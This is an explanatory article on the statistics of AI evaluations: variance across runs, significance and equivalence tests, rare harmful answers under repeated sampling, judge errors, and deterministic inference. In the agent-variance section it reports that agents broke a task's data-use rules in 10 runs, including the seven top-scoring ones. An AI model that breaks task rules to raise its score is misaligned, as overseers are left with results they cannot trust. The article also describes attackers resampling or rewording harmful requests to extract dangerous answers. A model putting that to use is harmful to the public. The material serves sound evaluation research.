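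The guidance also tests generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions. It can also show where repeated runs would help most. The language models averaged about 83% on both table word problems and logic problems, but they were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same logic problem, so repeating the logic problems would reduce uncertainty more.

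Miller's formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Safety tests often include several versions of the same request, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. In Miller's analysis of a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Testing at temperature zero can reduce the variation between answers, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature, because it can bias the score or increase the variation between questions. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. It scores 67% on average at temperature 1, but 75% at temperature zero, where it always gives the more likely answer. Repeated runs at temperature zero would vary less,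 but their scores would not reflect the model's performance at temperature 1.

### Agents vary more

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results before choosing the next step. This gives a small early difference between runs more opportunities to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two temperature settings for each model and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

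The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until it planned to "search" for some code in the first run and "check" it in the second. The model then looked in a single file and ended with a faulty fix in the first run, but searched a whole directory and solved the task in the second.

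In the same data, one model solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of a single run is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. The corresponding variances are 2.25 and about 4.5, so roughly half of the variance came from differences between repeated runs and half from differences between tasks.

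Other agent tests also have fairly stable average scores but unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times and got overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But for 16 of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs but only 14 in all three. Scores on a single task can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, warns that reporting only one run can make the same model look strong or weak.

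Ranking two agents reliably often takes more than a few runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The models ran on hosted services, so some of the variation may come from changes on the provider's side.

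In 10 of that study's 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about how to use the data. These included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding all 10 barely changed the spread between the six averages, so comparing averages would have given little sign of the rule-breaking.

### Three attacks in ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results in 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) completed it in 6 of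 10.

The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and from about 26% to 88% for 6. Any true rate between about 26% and 65% is consistent with both results.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so a direct test is better. Fisher's exact test takes as given that 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would divide those nine successes between the two groups of ten. About 37% of random divisions would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 (p = 0.37). A tester who got these two results from the same checkpoint would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

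AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. This would take a lot of compute, since each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. Even if the earlier checkpoint had also had ten attempts, this difference alone would give a p-value of about 0.21. Both results favour the newer checkpoint, so an improvement is plausible, but the completion counts do not prove it.

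Three complete attacks are enough to show that the model can carry out such an attack, and both checkpoints lead to that conclusion despite the uncertainty. The uncertainty does matter for judging whether the risk has grown or whether two tests involved the same model.

### Comparing the same prompts

Testers can detect smaller differences between two evaluations if both use the same prompts and the results are paired. For each prompt, testers subtract one result from the other, and then they average the differences, rather than comparing only the two overall rates as in an unpaired comparison. Some prompts are riskier than others in both evaluations, so subtraction removes much of the variation between prompts.

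In the earlier example, the developer found 15 harmful answers to 500 prompts and the outsider found 19. Suppose 3 prompts produced harmful answers both times, 12 only for the developer and 16 only for the outsider. Prompts with the same label both times don't affect the difference, so only the 28 that changed matter. McNemar's test checks whether a split of 12 to 16 is more uneven than fair coin tosses would typically produce, and it gives a p-value of 0.57. The standard error of the difference is √28/500, or 1.06 points, only slightly less than the 1.15 points for an unpaired comparison.

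Pairing helps so little here because most of the variation is between repeated answers to the same prompt, which averaging reduces but subtraction does not. If both testers collected ten answers per prompt from the same model, the standard error would be about 0.55 points without pairing and 0.31 with it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must score about 12 points apart for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

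A paired comparison needs each prompt's label from both evaluations. When a developer publishes only a failure rate, an outsider has to use the weaker unpaired test.

### Showing that two results agree

A p-value of 0.57 means only that the test found no clear difference between the developer's model and the outsider's. A small enough test will almost never find one, so the result does not show that the two models are equally safe. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. But the approximate 90% interval for the difference between their true success rates runs from −34 to +34 percentage points, so the matching scores are poor evidence that the two models are equally capable.

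To show agreement, testers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference above the margin and one to rule out a true difference below minus the margin. At the usual 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For the developer and the outsider, the difference is 0.8 points and the interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.5. With a margin of 2 points, they have shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

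The number of prompts needed depends on the margin m and on the share of prompts d that get different labels in the two evaluations. If the true difference is zero and each prompt has one answer per evaluation, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

In the example, about 24 of 500 prompts change label between two runs of an unchanged model, so d is 0.048. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,030 prompts, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. With ten answers per prompt in each evaluation, the original 500 prompts would be enough for a margin of about 0.9 points.

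Singh uses the same formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282. Each of the two one-sided tests then succeeds 80% of the time, but both succeed together only 60% of the time, because the measured difference can be too high or too low. Singh's recommended question counts should therefore be about 39% higher to give the intended 80% chance that both tests succeed.

Testers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to contain their interval. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance. The answers to individual questions in the tests behind these claims were not released either, so readers could not run a paired test themselves.

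The equivalence margin also has to suit the quantity being measured. *NOLLI* (2026), which introduces a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared 12 models' scores in the two languages with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of the models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the scores still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety test it could count failure rates of 3% and 12% as equivalent.

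## What does testing each prompt once miss?

Sending each prompt once can give a good estimate of a model's average failure rate, but it reveals very little about any particular prompt. Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent. A tester who sends it once will almost certainly get a safe answer and record a pass. If enough people send the same prompt after release, some will get a harmful answer.

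### How rare failures add up

Call the per-prompt harm probability p. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, k answers are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 0.01% for one draw and 63% for 10,000 draws. Sets of 10,000 draws contain one harmful answer on average, but some contain two or three, and more than a third contain none.

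| Per-prompt harm probability | 1 draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The formula requires each response to be sampled independently. A tester who uses the same seed for every request may get the same answer thousands of times and learn nothing from the repeats.

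The same reasoning shows what a tester can conclude from a clean result. If n draws produce no harmful answer, very high values of p become implausible, because they would probably have produced one. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If all n sampled answers to a prompt are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is probably below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. That bound is 3% after 100 safe answers and 0.03% after 10,000. The approximation is poor for very small n, where the exact bound is 45% after five safe answers and 95% after one. A single safe answer is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt rarely produces unsafe ones.

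If 500 different prompts each get one safe answer, the rule implies that the average failure rate over similar prompts is probably below 0.6%. A model that always fails on one prompt in 200 would satisfy this bound, and so would a model that fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt. Testing each prompt once cannot distinguish the first model, which has a few serious gaps, from the second, which has a small weakness everywhere.

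### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing each prompt once can miss. They sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set with its own judge model, to five open models without using any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The judge scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

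| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, so a request that failed once counts the same as one that failed 5,000 times. This share can be much higher than the failure rate across all answers. If 74% of requests each had a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest had none, only 0.07% of all answers would be harmful. Requests that produced no harmful answer in these draws could still produce one. Olmo 3 7B gave no harmful answer to about 82% of requests, but the rule of three only limits the harm probability of each to about 3 in 10,000.

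In the table's comparison, the researchers both increased the number of answers and switched from greedy decoding to sampling, so part of the rise could come from the switch. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept growing as they drew more answers at temperature 1, which shows that the number of draws also matters.

The number of draws can also change which model looks safer. With few draws, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with 1,000 draws per request it gave them to more. This can happen when one model has a few very risky prompts and the other has many slightly risky ones. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5 on 5% of prompts, model B does so with probability 0.001 on 50% of prompts, and both are safe on the rest. With one draw per prompt, A gives harmful answers to 2.5% of prompts on average and B to 0.05%.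 With 1,000 draws, A gives at least one harmful answer to 5% of prompts and B to about 32%. A still gives far more harmful answers overall, so B's worse result at 1,000 draws does not make it more dangerous for ordinary users.

Testing different wordings of a request can reveal more than repeating one wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to get around safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28 for the riskiest rewording. The lower figure is hard to check, but the researchers confirmed by direct sampling that the riskiest rewordings quickly produce harmful answers. Even thousands of samples from one wording are therefore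 a poor guide to how the model responds when other people word the same request differently.

They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among prompts outside the evaluation. If a share F of prompts has a harm probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts exceed the level, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Predictions made from 30% of the rewordings fitted the results for the other 70% well. This was probably an easy test, because a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

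### Estimating rare failures with fewer answers

Few testers can afford 10,000 answers per prompt. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a comparison model that produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. The estimate from k answers is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer from the comparison model, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model under test would give exactly that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the comparison model. The last factor, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

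Suppose the tested model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the comparison model 1 time in 10. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model, so each one gets a weight of 0.001. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from the comparison model finds about 100 harmful ones. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 answers drawn gives about 0.0001, which is the tested model's rate. If the tester instead drew 1,000 answers directly from the tested model, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

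In this idealised example, direct sampling would need about 1.1 million draws to be equally precise. In practice, the reduction in sample size is much smaller because the weights differ from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues report matching the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their comparison model is the tested model altered to refuse less often, and they keep it close to the original so that the weights do not vary too much.

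The published comparison measures the saving against 10,000 direct draws, which give imprecise estimates for rare failures. If 10 of those draws are harmful, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If p is 1 in 10,000, the draws will contain only about one harmful answer on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. It therefore supports the method for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000, but is much weaker evidence for estimates of 1 in a million. The method may also underestimate p if the comparison model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the tested model would give.

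Testers need the model's weights for this method. They have to create an altered version of the model for comparison and calculate the probability of each complete answer under both versions by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Users of a hosted model normally cannot do either. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of an answer, but many outside testers do not have those either.

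*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only a model's answers, but it varies the prompt and keeps greedy decoding. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that led to the most extreme answers, and searches for variations whose answers are at least as extreme. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, a failure that appears after three stages has a probability of roughly 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The paper applies the method to two hosted models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for excessively long answers.

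The result is the probability that a randomly generated prompt triggers the behaviour, and the researchers warn that it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It also does not measure how often one fixed prompt triggers the behaviour when the model samples its answers. To measure that on a hosted model, an outsider still has to send the prompt many times.

### When the judge makes rare mistakes

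Repeated draws also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent, a prompt that gets only safe answers has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of at least one false alarm in k draws. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. With 50 draws per prompt, it would flag 39.5% of prompts at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

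With 10,000 draws per request, even a very accurate judge could produce many false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 13 of every 100,000 safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B, spread evenly over the requests. About 73% of requests would then get at least one flag from these errors alone, close to the reported 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, 2 wrong flags in 100,000 would produce about the reported 17.9%. Ordinary checks of a judge cannot rule out such low error rates. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 safe answers without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

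The results for Olmo are some evidence against this explanation. If mistakes are spread evenly, the judge's false-positive rate on Olmo's answers cannot be much above 2 in 100,000, or more requests would have been flagged. The same rate on Llama's answers would account for only about 18 of the 74 percentage points. But judges may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They had Llama 2 7B answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8, without changing the wording. For each of three judges, they counted a request as a failure if the judge classified at least one answer as harmful.

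| Judge | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule: harmful if the answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |

With one answer per request, all three judges had reported 0% for this model. The keyword rule's 100% is clearly too high as a measure of harmful help, since it accepted some incoherent answers. The gaps between the judges may also partly reflect how the researchers chose which of the 100 answers to assess. One author then read answers and estimated the true figure at about 42%, but calls this estimate informal and subjective. It is close to the strictest judge's figure, which suggests that repeated sampling finds real failures and that a poor judge can double their apparent number.

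*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence about StrongREJECT, the judge that Angell and colleagues used. People checked 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful, most of them responses to jailbreaks, and rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless one, but it also notes that the most harmless rating was the most common, which supports the counts.) The judge was probably more accurate in the study by Angell and colleagues, who used no jailbreaks and required a score of at least 0.75 instead of anything above 0.5. Still, the result is a good reason to treat the 74.0% figure with caution.

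*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged answers before counting a prompt as a failure. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers and the tester draws 10,000 answers. A safe prompt gets at least one flag 63% of the time but three or more only 8% of the time. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 would almost always get at least three. But the rule also excludes most prompts that produce a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, which such a large test is meant to find.

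It may be better to have a person read the flagged answers. The reader needs to find only one harmful answer to confirm that a request can produce one, so checking the 74% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B might take reading a few hundred answers rather than three million. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling still found clearly more failures than single answers after an adjustment for false alarms.

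The judge's false alarms inflate an estimate of the harm probability, just as they inflate an average failure rate. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about eleven times the true value. Importance sampling does not fix this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the tested model's answers, including those it flags by mistake.

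### Who would encounter a one-in-10,000 failure?

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is negligible for someone who asks once, and asking five times raises it to only 0.05%. A single refusal in testing therefore describes fairly well what such a person will experience.

A persistent attacker can automate the request and send it 10,000 times, which gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. The attacker needs only one useful answer, so a low average failure rate is not enough protection if that answer could enable serious harm. But the attacker has to find the harmful answer among thousands of refusals and know whether it is correct, and a provider can notice an account that keeps sending the same dangerous request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out hosted models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. An attacker would also do better to vary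 the wording, which can raise the probability of a harmful answer far more than repeating the same request.

For a provider, the total number of requests matters. Angell and colleagues consider a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This gives one harmful answer a day on average. (Their formula also equates this average with the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day, but that chance is 63%.)

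To apply the same calculation to a real service, we need to know what share of its requests are risky. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and only risky requests can lead to harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one request in a million is risky, the service gives a harmful answer about once every ten days. If one in a thousand is risky, it gives about 100 a day. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A hundred rude messages a day may be tolerable at that scale, but one working set of instructions for a biological weapon would not be. A safety test with a few hundred draws cannot show that such a failure is rare enough.

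### More prompts or more answers?

With a fixed budget, a tester has to choose between trying more prompts and drawing more answers to each. If extra prompts cost nothing to write, the variance formula given earlier shows that trying more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average failure rate. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for its own estimator.

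For a fixed number of answers, testing more prompts also finds more failing prompts on average than repeating fewer prompts. Suppose 2% of prompts produce a harmful answer 1 time in 100 and the rest never do. If a tester can collect 10,000 answers, sending 10,000 prompts once each will find two failing prompts on average. Sending 100 prompts 100 times each will find about 1.3, because some of the repeats go to prompts that have already failed. Repeating prompts is useful when the tester has a limited set of them or needs to know how often a particular one fails.

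*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows the difference between the average and the number of failing prompts. Two small models answered 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt 5 times in one run and 150 times in another.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 draws | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 draws | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 draws | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 draws |
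|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The average barely changed, but the number of failing prompts doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Even 150 draws missed some failures, since 8 of the 84 Gemma prompts that failed in the short run never failed in the long one.

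These results conflict with a claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026). The study compared 3 answers per prompt with 20 to 100, using about 225 prompts and four models, and reported that estimated failure probabilities rise with the number of answers sampled. But the expected share of harmful answers is the same however many are sampled. Only the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer has to rise. The study's claim that sampling few answers underestimates risk is therefore true of the number of prompts that can fail, but not of the average failure rate.

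To find more of the hidden failures without repeating every prompt 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict risky prompts from their text and the results of the first five draws. They then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, or 2.54 and 1.87 times as many as a random selection would. A simpler rule that ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.40 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma.

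Some of these hidden failures could be errors by the judge. In a human check of 200 answers, about 19% of its flags were wrong. But independent false alarms spread evenly over the prompts cannot explain much of the result. The judge labeled 0.63% of Gemma's answers unsafe. If those labels were spread evenly, about 61% of prompts would have had at least one in 150 draws, but only 5% did. The labels are concentrated on a small group of prompts, so either the model is repeatedly unsafe on them or the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake.

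Other methods use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a total of 1,100 answers between new tasks and repeats. On a programming test, it gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. It is unclear whether the gain would be as large on safety tests, where failures are much rarer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes a safety test, JailbreakBench, and shows that such methods can leave many prompts untried when the total number of answers is small. After collecting as many answers as there were prompts, its method had tried only 26% of the prompts, and its estimates for the others depended entirely on prior assumptions.

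A reasonable compromise is to test many prompts once or a few times, then repeat the ones that are most likely to fail or would do the most damage if they did. The second group has to be small, because showing with 95% confidence that a prompt's chance of producing a harmful response is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples, none of them harmful, or three million for 100 prompts. For 95% confidence that the limit holds for all 100 prompts at once, each prompt needs about 76,000 samples. A developer with the weights may be able to reduce these numbers through importance sampling, but an outsider would have to request every sample from the provider.

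## Can deterministic inference make safety evaluations reproducible?

Deterministic inference can make a safety evaluation reproducible token for token, but only if the tester controls the server and keeps the hardware and software the same. The method fixes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, so a request gets the same logits whatever else the server is processing. This slows inference, and repeating an evaluation exactly does not make the measured failure rate more accurate.

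### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is a GPU program that carries out one step of a calculation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three kinds of step in a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token to keep them from being too large or too small. To do this, the kernel adds up their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes a token's whole sum on one core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

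In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products. Standard software has many kernels for this and picks one to suit the size of the matrices. The kernels split the sums differently and use different hardware instructions, which may add in different orders. Batch-invariant inference uses one kernel for every size. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that this is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own software. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger slowdown with the same kernels on a matrix size from Llama 3.1 8B. The batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one.

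Attention is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. A single core would be too slow on a long text, so the software splits the work among several. Standard software decides how many pieces it needs to keep the GPU busy, then divides the text evenly. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces. If the size is 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

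The server must also avoid cutting a prompt in the middle of a piece. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 post about the open-source serving program SGLang, gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts. The server can process 8,192 tokens at once, so it would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. The position of the cut would then depend on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, with pieces of 2,048 tokens, the server takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next round.

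### Does it work?

These kernels produced the 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman described earlier. LMSYS ran a broader test on Qwen3-8B with three attention programs and counted the distinct outputs in 50 trials. The table shows part of the results.

| Test | FlashInfer, normal | FlashAttention 3, normal | Triton, normal | All three, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt in batches of different sizes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
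| First 511 tokens of a long text | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| First 2,048 tokens | 18 | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| First 4,097 tokens | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether deterministic inference also stabilises safety labels. He reran 55 cases whose labels had changed with the batch in an earlier experiment, using three small models at temperature zero. With the standard version of vLLM, another widely used serving program, 22 labels changed, all on safety prompts. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, neither the labels nor the texts changed.

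This is good evidence that batching caused these flips, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped. When he read 63 candidate flips from the earlier experiment, he found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The automatic scorer had misclassified the rest, for example by treating a reworded refusal as a different response. He estimates that batching changed the model's behaviour in about 0.16% of all cases. Larsen's flip rates at temperature zero were much higher, but he used larger models, counted any change across five runs and had a language model judge the responses.

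A deterministic mode also doesn't make a borderline refusal more reliable in deployment. If rounding decides whether a model refuses a request, fixing the order of addition gives the tester the same response every time. That response may be a refusal even if the ordinary server sometimes answers the prompt. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the real service uses.

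### Where the guarantee stops

The deterministic modes work better for some models than others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of logits from vLLM and SGLang while varying how the server handled each request. Of the 784 comparisons per model, 296 varied the batch. The others varied how the server split the prompt, whether it reused saved results, and whether it computed a token's logits while processing a given text or while generating it. The table shows how many comparisons matched bit for bit.

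| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch tests (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests (of 784) | Gemma 3 4B, batch tests (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B, all tests (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 282 | 70 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 784 | 193 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 784 | 242 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 269 | 81 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 784 | 206 | 291 |
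| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 402 | 256 | 338 |

On Llama, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. On Gemma, all four had mismatches, even in the batch tests. One reason is that some of Gemma's attention layers use only recent tokens. With FlashAttention 3, the software decides whether to enforce this limit based on the longest text in the batch. That decision can change the order of addition for every request, so another user's long prompt can still affect the result.

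These tests compare logits, and most small differences in logits leave the text unchanged. Qin and colleagues also chose prompt lengths that were likely to expose problems. Still, a tester cannot assume that a mode called "deterministic" is deterministic for every model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the feature as in beta and lists the models on which its developers have verified it, including Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A tester can check an unlisted model by running the same prompts alone and in batches, then comparing the token probabilities.

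A deterministic mode that works perfectly still guarantees the same result only on the same type of hardware with the same software version. *CoRun* excludes other changes from its own guarantee, including changes to the number format and to the number of GPUs sharing the model. When several GPUs share a calculation, the software adds up their partial results in an order that can depend on the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* says that earlier batch-invariant kernels did not solve this problem. According to *CoRun*, one remedy is to combine the partial results in a tree that stays the same for any number of GPUs. Without such a method, an outsider who has the weights but only half as many GPUs as the developer may not be able to reproduce the developer's answers exactly.

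### How much speed does it cost?

In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. The table shows these and later results as throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second.

| Source | Software | Throughput lost |
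|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | vLLM with the first deterministic kernels | 53% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | The same with improved attention | 38% |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | About 25% on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang | 24% to 36% |
| *CoRun*, August 2026 | vLLM | Up to 74% |

The tests used different models, GPUs and workloads, and *CoRun* tested much larger models than the others, so the table does not show that the overhead has risen. But SGLang's deterministic mode does seem to be faster than vLLM's. When Qin and colleagues ran both on the same GPU with long conversations, SGLang finished sooner.

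Several 2026 projects try to make deterministic inference faster. *CoRun* keeps the fast standard kernels but fixes the batch size. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Most standard kernels treat every place in a batch of a given size alike, so a request's output doesn't depend on which other requests are in the batch. *CoRun* changes the few steps for which this is not true. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

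This design suits a safety evaluation because thousands of prompts keep most places in the batch full. It is a poor choice for a server with few requests, because the GPU spends most of its time on dummy tokens. The published check of *CoRun*'s determinism covers only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer. It compared token probabilities, which is stricter than comparing text, and they matched exactly. However, eight tokens are too few to reveal problems that appear later in an answer.

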